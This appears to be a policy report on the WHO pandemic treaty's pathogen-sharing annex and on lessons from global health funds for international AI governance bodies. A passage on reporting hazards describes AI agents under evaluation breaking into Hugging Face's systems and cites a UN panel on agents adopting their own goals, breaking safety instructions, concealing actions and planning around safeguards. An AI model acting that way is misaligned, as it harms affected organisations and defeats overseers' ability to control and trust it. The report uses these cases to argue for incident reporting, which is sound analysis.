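A company developing a vaccine needs a sample of the pathogen or its genetic sequence. The countries where outbreaks begin often cannot make vaccines themselves, and in 2021 many of them waited months for doses. PABS is a bargain in which countries share pathogens quickly and manufacturers give up part of what they produce. The treaty puts these two kinds of sharing "on an equal footing". The system would work in five steps.

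1. **Detection.** A laboratory finds a pathogen that might cause a pandemic. The government assesses the risk and notifies the WHO.
2. **Sharing.** Laboratories in a WHO-coordinated network receive samples, and databases receive the genetic sequence. Each sample and sequence carries a permanent identifier so that others can trace its use.
3. **Contracts.** Manufacturers that take part sign legally binding contracts with the WHO.
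4. **Reserved production.** In a pandemic emergency, each of these manufacturers gives the WHO rapid access to a share of its vaccines, treatments and tests as it makes them. The target is 20%. At least 10% must be a donation, and the WHO can buy the rest at affordable prices.
5. **Allocation.** The WHO's share goes to countries according to public health risk and need, with particular attention to developing countries. The new supply network may help to deliver it.

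The adopted treaty includes the reserved share and the principle for allocating it, but most details of the first three steps are still under negotiation. Third World Network's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that by September governments had largely agreed on the sequence of risk assessment, notification, sharing and permanent identifiers, but not on whether any of it would be a legal obligation.

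Countries also disagree about how soon to report a discovery. Many developed countries want governments to notify the WHO within 24 hours of identifying a pathogen with pandemic potential. Other countries want to assess the risk first, because their scientists may find a new virus in a remote animal population where it poses no immediate danger to people. The European Union fears that a government could use the risk assessment as a reason to keep a discovery to itself.

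#### An example with doses

Suppose three manufacturers make a vaccine in a pandemic emergency and two of them have signed contracts with the WHO. The figures are in millions of doses a month.

| Manufacturer | Output | Contract | Donated to the WHO | Reserved at affordable prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | Yes | 10 | 10 |
| B | 60 | Yes | 6 | 6 |
| C | 40 | No | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 200 | | 16 | 16 |

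The WHO can obtain 32 million doses a month, or 16% of world output. A third contract would raise this to 40 million. If B provided only the minimum donation, which the treaty's flexibility for individual manufacturers might allow, the 32 million would fall to 26 million. If A's government banned exports, the WHO would have only B's 12 million. The contracts bind companies but do not by themselves bind the governments that can ban exports. The zero draft would have addressed this more directly by committing countries with factories to help export the doses. The adopted treaty requires only that the annex work in a way that facilitates exports.

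By December 2021, people around the world had received 9.72 billion doses of COVID-19 vaccine. If every manufacturer had signed the treaty, its 10% minimum would have supplied roughly 972 million doses, almost exactly what COVAX delivered that year without a treaty. A 20% share would have been close to COVAX's target of 2 billion. The main gain would have been earlier supply, because the treaty's share would have applied from the first batches.

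The 20% share is also limited to pandemic emergencies, so it would not have applied to the 2026 Ebola outbreak, which was only an emergency of international concern, even if the treaty had been in force. For emergencies below the pandemic level, the treaty only requires the annex to contain options for access to products. Ramakrishnan reports that some developed countries want samples of pathogens that could cause such emergencies but will not promise products in return. An unnamed delegate from a developing country told Third World Network that without early benefits, governments like theirs could not accept a duty to share.

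### The African and European models

Two competing designs for the annex came before the seventh round of talks in July 2026, a "federated" model from the Africa Group and a "hybrid" one from the European Union. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, Buder's briefing for the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, finds that they have much in common. Both include a WHO-coordinated laboratory network, existing sequence databases and legally binding contracts. They differ on where samples and data should be kept, the terms on which others can use them, and when users begin to owe something in return.

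#### The federated model

Under the African proposal, each country or region would keep its own samples and data. According to *Pandemic Talks* (Cullinan, 2026), a manufacturer seeking access would register once with a central catalogue, which would pass its request to the country or region that held the data. The manufacturer would accept that holder's terms and sign a contract with the WHO to donate 10% of its products and supply another 10% at cost. It would then run its analysis on the holder's computers and receive only the results.

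This makes it hard to use a pathogen without promising something in return, and it lets the country of origin see who has used its data. The main criticism, from the European Union and others, is that it could slow research down. In response, the African proposal cites a similar European system for human genetic data, which covers 22 countries and answers queries in about 5 to 30 minutes. That is a fair answer about the technology, but agreeing the legal terms could take longer than the queries, especially if many countries added terms of their own.

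#### The hybrid model

The European proposal starts from the fact that scientists already share sequences in many ways. Samples within the system would go through the WHO's laboratory network, with binding obligations that depend on the type of user and whether there is an emergency. But countries could also share pathogens outside the system on terms they agreed with the recipient (Cullinan, 2026, *Pandemic Talks Consider Two Opposing Models for Pathogen Sharing*).

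Alexandra Finch of the Panel for a Global Public Health Convention told an interviewer that this matches how scientists behaved in recent Ebola and hantavirus outbreaks. Some used GenBank, a public database anyone can search without registering, and others used more restricted platforms. She thinks a hybrid could bring in more benefits, but only with enforceable obligations and identifiers that show where the data went.

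Critics object that a second route would undermine the first. Sangeeta Shashikant of Third World Network argues that the hybrid would break the treaty's promise of equal footing by letting users obtain samples without benefit-sharing conditions and access sequences anonymously. Lauren Paremoer of the People's Health Movement also warned of a "two-track system", according to Health Policy Watch's *No Pandemic Agreement Annex by World Health Assembly, Says Civil Society*.

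The critics have a strong point about incentives. In the example, A gives up a fifth of its output each month, half of it for nothing. If A could download the sequence from an open database, it would have little commercial reason to sign. But the federated model has a milder form of the same weakness, because it works only if nobody publishes the sequence elsewhere, and a single laboratory anywhere could do so.

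#### Separating the doses from the data

Knowledge Ecology International, an American group that works on access to medicines, has proposed a way around this. Governments would let manufacturers register or sell pandemic products only if they had an agreement with the WHO, regardless of where they had obtained the pathogen or sequence. Scientists could then share data freely, and companies would still have to provide doses.

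The zero draft would similarly have counted any production of a pandemic vaccine as use of a shared pathogen, whatever technology or information the company had relied on. The adopted text instead refers to "participating" manufacturers and leaves the annex to define them. The American group's proposal seems the best answer to the problem of free sequences, because a company cannot avoid it by changing databases. But it would work best if countries with large drug markets adopted it, and many of those countries have resisted tighter conditions on their manufacturers.

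Neither official model would make the WHO a strong centre. Under the federated model, countries would keep control of the pathogens, while the WHO would run the catalogue and sign the contracts. The hybrid model would place more of the physical samples in a WHO-coordinated network, but users could bypass it. Under both models, the WHO's influence would come mainly from its contracts.

### The dispute over contracts

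Both sides accept binding contracts in principle, but they disagree mostly about who has to sign, at what stage, and with what obligations. Cullinan (2026), in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*, reports that by September 2026 almost every regional bloc that spoke at the opening of the eighth round was calling for contracts.

A standard contract would set the same basic terms in advance for every manufacturer of a given kind. COVAX's experience supports this, because a buyer that starts negotiating mid-pandemic has to compete with rich governments that can pay more. A standard contract would also let countries see what they would receive before they committed to sharing. But a firm that makes one simple test cannot contribute in the same way as one that makes hundreds of millions of vaccine doses. The treaty allows for this by letting the share above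 the minimum vary with a manufacturer's nature and capacity, although more variation leaves more to negotiate when an emergency begins.

Each side's concession depends on the other's. Developing countries will not accept a firm duty to share until they know what the contracts contain, and developed countries do not want conditions that could delay access. Americo Zampetti, the European Union's negotiator, warned in September that "ideological polarisation" over access could derail the treaty (Cullinan, 2026, *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’*). Ramakrishnan, in a calmer account of the next round, describes slow progress on definitions, including a provisional understanding that the system should cover both a list of known pathogens and new ones that meet agreed criteria.

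The ninth round ran from 2 to 13 November 2026. Anne-Claire Amprou, France's global health ambassador, joined as co-chair, having co-chaired the last stage of the talks on the main treaty. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) reports opening statements that show how far apart the blocs still were. Algeria, for the African states, again asked for a discussion of the federated model and rejected a system of "access by design and benefit by convenience". Pakistan's delegate, for the Eastern Mediterranean region, answered the point about open databases, and argued that having a sequence available somewhere is not the same as timely, lawful and traceable access under agreed rules. Tedros urged the negotiators to settle for a system that works and improve it later.

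The round ended without an agreement. *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (News.at, 2026) reports that Tovar da Silva Nunes of Brazil, the other co-chair, spoke of considerable progress on both access and benefits, and that Amprou called the talks remarkably constructive. Chairs have an interest in sounding hopeful, and similar statements followed earlier rounds that also produced no annex. Further rounds in January, February and March 2027 will overlap with the campaign to choose the WHO's next Director-General. *Global Health Negotiations Proceed in the Backdrop of Elections at the WHO* (Patnaik, 2026) describes that campaign as the background to the talks.

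### Whether a stronger centre was the aim

Neither the zero draft nor the adopted text does much to address the WHO's relations with Gavi, the Global Fund and the other partnerships. The treaty would have had to do this to reverse the fragmentation of global health. The zero draft required respect for the competencies of other organisations. The adopted text leaves the supply tasks to whichever bodies are best placed, and only has governments encourage existing funders to reduce the burden on countries. Governments left the wider question of who does what to the separate task force on reform.

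Fairness in access was a more prominent aim from the start. Equity headed the zero draft's longest set of practical commitments, and press coverage at the time presented it as the point of the project, as in Lincoln Daily News' *Draft WHO pandemic deal pushes for equity to avoid COVID 'failure' repeat*. Many supporters saw a central role for the WHO as a means to that end, because somebody has to hold the reserved doses and decide who receives them. Indonesia, speaking for a cross-regional group of countries in November, said no country wants its response to the next pandemic "to depend on charity".

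Governments also dropped support for patent waivers and a fixed share of GDP for international aid, both meant to help poorer countries, so they did not necessarily sacrifice the WHO's authority to protect fairness. The reserved 20% survived in a slightly weaker form. Its costs would fall only on companies that had agreed to take part, and only during a pandemic emergency. The clauses that governments removed or softened would mostly have bound governments themselves, and many would have applied all the time. This fits the third reading of the WHO's history, in which governments limit any central body that might constrain them. Less powerful governments guard their independence too. The African states want more control over manufacturers, and they also insist on keeping their own pathogens and data.

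### Strength or weakness without the United States

Observers disagree about what the result means for cooperation among states. Chatham House, a British policy institute, warned in 2025 that it might weaken multilateralism, and there is a good case for that view. A treaty with few firm duties can make a problem look solved when it is not, and can use up the political attention that a stronger treaty would need. If governments repeatedly fail to finish the annex, they could also come to rely on regional or bilateral deals, as the United States already does. Global Health Hub Germany's *Global Health at a Crossroads* called the annex talks a critical test of multilateral cooperation.

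Supporters point out that members managed to agree on a treaty at all. Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand and co-chair of an independent panel on the pandemic, welcomed the text in April 2025. According to NZ Herald, she told reporters that members had chosen to work together "at a time when multilateralism is under threat". The American government had announced its departure from the WHO three months earlier, but no state opposed the treaty when the Assembly voted in May. In September 2026 world leaders at the UN General Assembly again called on governments to complete the annex.

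The May 2025 vote is weaker evidence of commitment than it appears, because governments had postponed the part that would require manufacturers to give up products and countries to give up control over samples. Most governments have kept negotiating for another eighteen months, which is better evidence, although the talks have not yet produced a result.

The absence of the United States matters most for the supply of doses. An American company could still sign a contract with the WHO, since the treaty does not limit participation to manufacturers in countries that ratify. But its government would have no treaty obligation to let the doses leave and, under the American group's proposal, no duty to make registration depend on a contract. If other governments finish the annex in May 2027, they will have shown they can agree on rules without the United States. The supply of vaccines under those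 rules will depend on how many large manufacturers sign and whether their governments allow exports while their own people are still waiting for doses.

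## Where governing AI resembles governing health, and where it does not

When governments began work on a pandemic treaty in 2021, they already had the WHO to host the talks and administer the result. AI has no such organisation, so governments have set up several bodies with different members and very different powers. The table shows the status of the main ones in early December 2026.

| Body or process | Who takes part | What it can do | Status |
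|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 independent experts | Assess the evidence | Preliminary report in July 2026, first thematic brief in September |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All UN members | Hold discussions | First session in July 2026, second in preparation |
| Network of national AI institutes | Governments whose institutes test AI models | Compare testing methods | Began in November 2024 |
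| OECD and G7 | Mostly rich democracies | Agree non-binding principles | OECD principles date from 2019, G7 code of conduct from 2023 |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | European and some other states | Bind the states that ratify it | No ratifications by August 2026 |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | 38 founding members | Coordinate policy, train people, share technology | Signed in July 2026, not yet operating |
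| European Union | 27 states | Evaluate models, restrict their sale, fine companies | Powers apply since August 2026 |
| US–China dialogue | Two governments | Talk, and warn each other of incidents | Agreed in September 2026, details not public |

### The main AI bodies

The UN General Assembly created the panel and the Global Dialogue in August 2025. The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026 and called for an inclusive, collaborative system of AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, points out that neither process can produce binding law and that the UN is not discussing an AI treaty. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) adds that governments and companies disagree about the risks,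 the safeguards and who should set them.

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is the nearest thing to a general AI organisation. China proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai a year later. They included Russia, Brazil, Serbia, ten African countries and twelve Asian ones, but not the United States or any EU member (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). By November it had 38 founding members, and China had become the first to ratify the agreement (曹 and 孙, 2026, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*). The agreement needs only three ratifications to take effect.

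Magliveras describes an organisation for civilian AI that would match members' needs with suppliers, train people, and align national rules and technical standards. He does not list inspections among its functions. If all 38 founders join, 26 of them form a quorum, and 18 of those 26 can take a decision if they cannot reach consensus.

The United States and China deal with each other mostly outside these bodies. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes them moving apart, but *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that they held a first dialogue on AI in September. Days later they agreed to continue it and to open a channel for warnings about AI incidents. The two governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the American one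 uses President Trump's name for AI, "super intelligence".

The channel is still mostly a promise. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement on who would staff it or what would follow an alert. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said that Trump and Xi had agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026).

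Of the bodies in the table, only the EU can penalise a company. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the EU, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). These powers do not apply to a company that sells only outside the EU.

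### No organisation to build around

The health funds formed around the WHO, which already had nearly every state as a member and could make regulations that bind them by default. AI governance has had many bodies from the start, but no central one. In 2020 Cihon and colleagues found UN agencies, standards organisations and treaty conferences all working on parts of AI. They expected this fragmentation to last for the time being, and it has lasted for the six years since.

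The critics' main charge, that the health funds drew money and influence away from the WHO, has no direct equivalent in AI because there is no central AI agency. But the funds also relied on the WHO. Gavi could concentrate on buying vaccines because the WHO provided guidance on them. Without such an agency, a fund that gave poorer countries access to AI would have to judge the safety of models itself, or rely on assessments by the companies or a few national institutes. This is an inference from the health case, but it suggests that the order in which governments create these bodies matters.

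Some authors do use the WHO as a precedent. In Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), the legal scholar Jianyun Huang argues that governments need a dedicated organisation for AI, like the WHO for health and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for nuclear technology. Huang's version of WAICO would set binding safety standards, monitor compliance and run a fund for technology transfer, which is far more than the signed agreement provides. The essay mentions the WHO only once and does not discuss the funds that were created alongside it or how often states have ignored its advice.

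### The five functions compared

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) draw on the health funds in the most detail, in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*. They list eight tasks that international bodies might perform and group them into four possible institutions. One would build expert consensus, one would set safety standards and perhaps monitor compliance, one would spread access to advanced AI, and one would carry out safety research. Several of the researchers worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, companies that such institutions would affect.

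They model the access body on Gavi and the Global Fund, and the standard-setting body on organisations that deal with civil aviation, nuclear energy and money laundering rather than on the WHO. The table below extends the comparison to all five functions that organisations perform in global health.

| Function | In health | Closest thing in AI | How far the comparison holds | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
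| Setting norms | WHO guidelines and regulations | OECD principles, technical standards, EU law | Partly: common rules help everyone, but safety rules ask the leaders to hold back | Völkerrechtsblog |
| Surveillance | Governments report outbreaks to the WHO | UN panel, national institutes, US–China channel | Partly: incidents often begin inside companies | Inference |
| Financing countries | Gavi, the Global Fund and others | No large fund | Well, for access to safe systems | Ho and colleagues |
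| Buying and market shaping | Pooled orders and purchase guarantees | No large joint buyer | Weakly: companies already build the main products for rich customers | Inference |
| Technical assistance | The WHO and eight other bodies | WAICO's planned training, UN agencies | Well | Inference |

Financing and technical assistance carry over best from health to AI because the problem is similar. Vaccines reached poor countries late because those countries could not pay for them, and Ho and colleagues expect AI to be late in reaching societies that lack internet access, computing power or trained people. They also warn that access may achieve little without education and infrastructure. COVAX had this problem when vaccines arrived in some countries before the money to distribute them.

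Market shaping carries over less well to AI. A vaccine manufacturer has to build extra capacity for poor countries before it knows what they will pay, and Gavi's purchase guarantee addressed that risk. An AI company already trains its model for rich customers and can then offer the same model elsewhere for roughly the cost of running it. Pooled buying might still lower the price, but a guarantee would matter only for products that no company would otherwise make, such as a model for a language with few paying users.

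AI also differs from vaccines in that it can be misused. Nobody can turn a dose of vaccine against someone else, but Ho and colleagues point out that AI systems that help with chemistry or programming can also help people make weapons or attack computer networks. An access body for AI would therefore have to refuse some users or uses, which Gavi rarely needs to consider. It also could not recall a model once people had downloaded it. WAICO could soon face this problem, since its agreement encourages members to develop open-source AI together.

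### Supplying goods and restraining actors

The health funds mostly supply things that people want. Donors pay, countries receive vaccines or medicines, and manufacturers make sales. Rules against dangerous AI development, by contrast, would require the most powerful states and companies to give something up. Ho and colleagues note that AI brings large geopolitical benefits, so governments may prefer not to regulate it properly, and that opponents of regulation already appeal to national competitiveness.

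Failures also spread differently. If one of ten vaccine funds collapses, the children the other nine have vaccinated are still protected. But in the invented example below, a severe accident at any one of ten AI developers harms everyone, and each developer's chance of an accident is independent of the others'.

| Situation | Yearly risk at each of nine developers | Yearly risk at the tenth | Chance of at least one severe accident in a year |
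|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1% | 1% | 9.6% |
| Nine become more careful | 0.1% | 1% | 1.9% |
| The tenth then cuts corners | 0.1% | 10% | 10.8% |

The nine developers cut their own risk by nine-tenths, yet the total risk ends up slightly higher than at the start. Their care still helps, because without it the total in the last row would be about 18%. But however careful they are, they cannot bring the total below the tenth developer's 10%. If safety work also slows the nine down, the tenth gains an advantage by skipping it. In global health, a second vaccine fund may duplicate the first one's work or compete with it for donors, but it cannot cancel out the first one's vaccinations.

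However, some parts of health, such as disease reporting, also depend on the least careful participant, because an outbreak that one government hides can reach every other country. The International Health Regulations are therefore a better precedent for AI safety rules than Gavi, and states' poor compliance with the Regulations is discouraging.

Health also offers one small example of successful restraint. After smallpox was eradicated, governments agreed to keep the virus in only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, and the WHO has inspected both. But the two powers gave up little by agreeing, because the virus had no commercial value and they got to keep it. The leading AI models, by contrast, are valuable, and the companies that own them are competing to improve them.

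When health negotiators did ask rich countries to give something up, first for COVAX and then in the pandemic treaty, those countries resisted. Global health governance therefore provides much more evidence about supplying goods than about restraining powerful actors.

Two of the eight tasks that Ho and colleagues list directly concern restraint, and neither closely matches any of the five health functions. They are monitoring whether states and companies comply with agreed rules, and controlling the inputs to AI, such as computing power. Some governments already control inputs through export rules, and by 2023 American, Japanese and Dutch rules prevented the sale of certain AI chips and chip-making equipment to China. Export controls are among the few existing ways to slow an AI developer in another country, though the governments that use them act for themselves and not for an international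 body. In health, by contrast, India's export halt in 2021 disrupted the international system for supplying vaccines.

Ho and colleagues think monitoring would be very difficult between rival powers, but that these powers could still share an interest in the safety of advanced systems. The US–China dialogue gives this idea a little support, though neither government has yet agreed to let the other check anything.

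### Companies' knowledge and money

Cihon and colleagues argue that talks on a new technology tend to be slow when a few states have much more at stake than the rest, or when companies know much more about it than governments do. They think both are true of AI.

The second condition also applies to health, but less strongly. According to MSF, the people who designed Gavi's pneumococcal commitment did not know what the vaccines cost to make. But a manufacturer has to give regulators its trial results before it can sell a vaccine, so public authorities know a good deal about its safety. AI companies have mostly decided for themselves what to test and what to publish, although the EU can now demand more. Ho and colleagues worry that even an international safety project could fail to get access to the leading models, and that it might draw researchers away from the companies where they are most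 useful.

The difference in buying power is clearer. Gavi can influence vaccine manufacturers because it buys for dozens of countries. AI companies have many other customers and investors, and Magliveras puts investment in the field at many hundreds of billions of dollars. An AI fund the size of the Global Fund could buy poor countries a lot of access to AI, but it would have little influence over what the leading companies build.

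Companies might instead fund the AI bodies. Magliveras reports that WAICO may accept money from corporations and individuals as well as its members' annual contributions. Its council has to approve each contribution, and the money must not distort the organisation's purposes. This safeguard is sensible, but the WHO's experience suggests that it may not be enough. Earmarked grants determined which of its official purposes the WHO could afford to pursue, even without changing those purposes. The conflict of interest would be worse in an AI body with safety duties, because it would be taking money from companies whose products it had to judge.

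### Reporting hazards

In both fields, those who first learn of a danger have reasons to keep it to themselves. A government that reports an outbreak may face travel bans, and one that shares virus samples may receive no vaccine in return. An AI company that reports a serious failure may help attackers, reveal to rivals what its model can do, or draw regulators' attention. Governments have even stronger reasons for secrecy about military AI systems.

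An incident in 2026 showed why other countries would want to know. AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) warns that a local failure like this could spread across organisations and borders, and suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. The panel published its assessment within months, so outside experts can learn something after the event. But the panel can only advise, and none of the worldwide bodies in the first table could have required OpenAI to report the breach.

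A duty to report would also need a definition of what to report. The health regulations include one, and laboratory tests can identify a virus, as they did in the 2026 Ebola outbreak. The public statements on the US–China channel give no threshold for reporting, and AI has no equivalent of a laboratory test that both governments would accept. The two governments could still agree on simple triggers for a report, such as an AI system breaking into another company's network.

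A virus can spread unnoticed, but it cannot deliberately evade surveillance, as an AI agent might. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they have done. The panel doubts that today's safeguards will work once agents can understand them and plan around them. Panel member Qinghua Lu sees useful models in how aviation, medicine and cybersecurity report incidents and invite independent scrutiny, but warns that these practices may not be enough for more capable agents.

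### Five years of talks and a 3.6-month doubling time

Governments have been negotiating over pandemics for five years, and AI capabilities change much faster than those talks have moved. METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, in the hours a skilled person would need. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks. In those twenty months, the pandemic negotiators settled the main text of their treaty but did not finish its annex.

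In July, the UN panel's preliminary report estimated a slower rate, with the complexity of the tasks AI can handle doubling every four to seven months, according to The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026). The table below applies the different rates to the roughly 30 months from now until mid-2029, when the pandemic treaty might take effect if the remaining talks go well. It starts from 27 hours and counts 2,000 hours as a working year.

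| Doubling time | Doublings in 30 months | Task length in mid-2029 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 8.3 | About 8,700 hours, or more than four working years |
| 4 months | 7.5 | About 4,900 hours, or nearly two and a half working years |
| 7 months | 4.3 | About 530 hours, or three working months |

These figures are arithmetic, not a forecast, since progress could slow or speed up. But even at the slowest rate, rules negotiators wrote for today's systems would apply to systems that can handle tasks about twenty times as long.

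The number of developers could change too. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million when talks begin would cost roughly $300,000 after five years. Governments might start by negotiating rules for a handful of companies and finish with rules that have to cover hundreds. Waiting for better evidence is also risky. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports the UN panel's warning that by the time the evidence on AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it.

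Negotiations are slow in other fields too. Cihon and colleagues point out that the Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. But a slow agreement can still set lasting rules. The 2005 health regulations stood almost unchanged for twenty years and applied to swine flu and COVID-19, neither of which existed when governments wrote the regulations. They lasted because they set general duties to detect and report outbreaks and a procedure for declaring emergencies. By analogy, AI rules on reporting incidents, testing models before release and protecting them from theft could outlast several generations of models. Limits tied to a particular test score or amount of computing power would go out of date much sooner.

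Lawyers have also suggested ways to build change into a treaty. In a Völkerrechtsblog essay, Huang recommends that governments first agree on a framework convention, then add obligations through protocols as consensus grows. Cihon and colleagues mention periodic renegotiation and sunset clauses, under which rules expire unless governments renew them. A framework convention can cause delays if it depends on later agreements, as with the Pandemic Agreement, whose unfinished annex has held up everything else. An AI convention could avoid this by taking effect without its protocols, but it might still attract little support. Magliveras reports that fewer than half of the eligible states had signed the Council of Europe's AI convention nearly two years after it opened for signature, and that none had ratified it.

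WAICO went from proposal to signature in a year, which shows that governments can move faster. But its agreement consists mostly of promises to cooperate, and the United States is not a member. A treaty that required the leading developers to limit their work would need both the American and Chinese governments to join, and would probably take much longer.

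## What each reading of the health case implies for an AI agency

When writers on AI governance draw on global health, they mostly cite Gavi and the Global Fund, which several recommend as models for spreading access to AI. They say much less about whether such funds weakened the WHO, which is disputed. The dispute matters for an AI agency because each reading favours a different design, and some of the choices would be hard to reverse once a fund had its own donors, staff and board.

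### Six considerations for and against a single body

Cihon and colleagues compare a single AI body with several on six points, using examples mostly from trade, the environment and arms control. The right-hand column of the table compares their arguments with the record of global health governance. That comparison is an inference and not part of their paper.

| Consideration | What Cihon and colleagues argue | What the health record suggests |
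|---|---|---|
| Political power | Favours one body. Environmental treaties avoid trade measures for fear of clashing with World Trade Organization rules | A formal title gives little power by itself, since states often ignored the WHO's advice |
| Efficiency and participation | Favours one body. Poorer states and civil society cannot afford to attend every forum | Agrees. One ministry could face 15 to 19 funding rounds in fifteen years |
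| Slowness and brittleness | Favours several. In 1947, 19 countries agreed tariff cuts in 8 months; 125 parties later needed 91 months | Agrees. The pandemic treaty is unfinished after five years |
| Breadth against depth | Favours several. Negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join | Agrees. Governments removed many firm duties from the pandemic treaty |
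| Forum shopping | Could go either way. Rich states moved talks on intellectual property to suit themselves, but campaigners also changed forums to get landmines banned | Could go either way. Donors gained control by moving to the funds, and civil society gained votes |
| Coordination | Could go either way. Separate trade agreements gradually merged, but the ozone treaty encouraged gases that warm the climate | Could go either way. COVAX's partners left delivery short of money, while the Ebola vaccine partners divided their work well |

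The health case is most informative about political power. An AI agency would probably not gain the influence that Cihon and colleagues expect of a central body if it had a broad mandate but, like the WHO, could impose few penalties and had little money to spend freely.

They think corporations may find a single body easier to capture because their lobbyists have only one target, and they cite the WHO during the 2009 flu pandemic as an example. But they also point out that when there are many forums, powerful actors can send people to all of them, while smaller actors cannot. The Gates Foundation, which has influence at the WHO, Gavi and other partnerships, fits this second argument.

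The health case also weakens one of their arguments for having several bodies, which is that a decentralised system fails completely only if all its parts fail at once. In 2025 the WHO, Gavi and the Global Fund all lost money at about the same time because they relied on many of the same donors. Several AI bodies that depended on the same few governments or companies would be less independent than they looked.

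### Two proposals modelled on the health funds

Ho and colleagues call their access body the Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies that would buy access to advanced systems or pay developers to adapt them. They give three reasons why the market may not provide access well enough. Commercial systems may not work well in every language or region, companies may charge more than poorer users can pay, and they may refuse to give local developers the deeper access to models they need.

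A separate organisation would set safety standards. Ho and colleagues suggest, more tentatively, that this organisation and the Collaborative could support each other, because governments might accept safety rules in return for membership. To limit misuse, the Collaborative might have to exclude states likely to use AI for non-peaceful ends, or admit only those that had accepted the rules.

A plan from the Institute for Technology and Society in Rio de Janeiro (ITS Rio) follows Gavi more closely. *Building a Global Alliance for Compute Power*, a draft from before February 2025, proposes a partnership to give developing countries computing power. Governments, technology companies, researchers and civil society would all have seats on its board. Donors would pledge money for several years at a time, recipient countries would pay a growing share as their economies grew, and regional hubs would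 provide computing power and training.

The alliance could also sell bonds, as Gavi does. Donor governments sign binding pledges to pay over 10 to 20 years, investors buy bonds backed by those pledges, and Gavi can spend the money immediately. This suits vaccines because a child vaccinated today stays protected while the donors pay. It is less suited to computer chips, since the computing power needed to train the most advanced models doubles about every six months, according to ITS Rio. At that rate the requirement grows 64-fold in three years, so donors could still be paying for a computing centre long after it had fallen far behind what those models need. Buildings, power lines, skills training, and chips that only run or adapt existing models would keep their value for longer.

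ITS Rio treats Gavi as a success and does not address the charge that Gavi weakened the WHO, although its history of Gavi is relevant to that charge. An earlier body, the Children's Vaccine Initiative, had raised too little money and clashed with the WHO before Gavi replaced it. In its first five years Gavi had fewer than 15 staff, who worked from UNICEF's Geneva office, and the heads of the WHO and UNICEF took turns chairing its board. The WHO therefore began with far more influence over Gavi than its single vote gives it now.

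### The UN's proposed fund

The UN has a plan for an access fund but has not yet created the fund. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, proposed the idea. UN members then asked the Secretary-General for ways to finance AI capacity in poorer countries, and António Guterres responded with *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025).

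Under this plan, the fund would start with $1 billion to $3 billion in voluntary contributions. It would help countries with almost no AI capacity to acquire basic skills, data, computing power and models, and to write a national strategy, which 84% of the least developed countries lacked in 2024. A committee that included donors, UN bodies and recipients would guide the fund, and independent experts would assess projects. The first group of countries would need two to four years. The fund could close once it had met its goals, which would be a useful departure from the large health funds, none of which has a closing date.

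The United Nations report presents the Global Fund as a model for paying by results and giving national committees a role. It also warns of problems seen in health funding, including duplicated administration and competition between funds. To address them, it proposes a platform where funders would share plans and agree on common goals, but each would keep full control of its own money. Health funders made similar promises in the Lusaka Agenda of 2023, but three years later their grant cycles still had little in common.

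In February 2026 Guterres set a target of $3 billion for a global AI fund, which he said was less than one per cent of a single technology company's annual revenue (UN News, 2026). In July he said he would soon present recommendations (The Eastleigh Voice, *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*). By then more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres for a UN network to share AI expertise. In late November, allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) still described the fund as a proposal. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will probably have to raise the money.

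Even the full $3 billion would not make poorer countries independent of the leading developers. The UN counts 92 countries as vulnerable because they are poor, landlocked or small islands. If they shared the money equally, each would get about $33 million, less than half the $70 million that ITS Rio gives as the cost of a single three-month training run. The money could still pay for training people and adapting existing models, which is closer to what the UN intends.

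### An access fund that comes first

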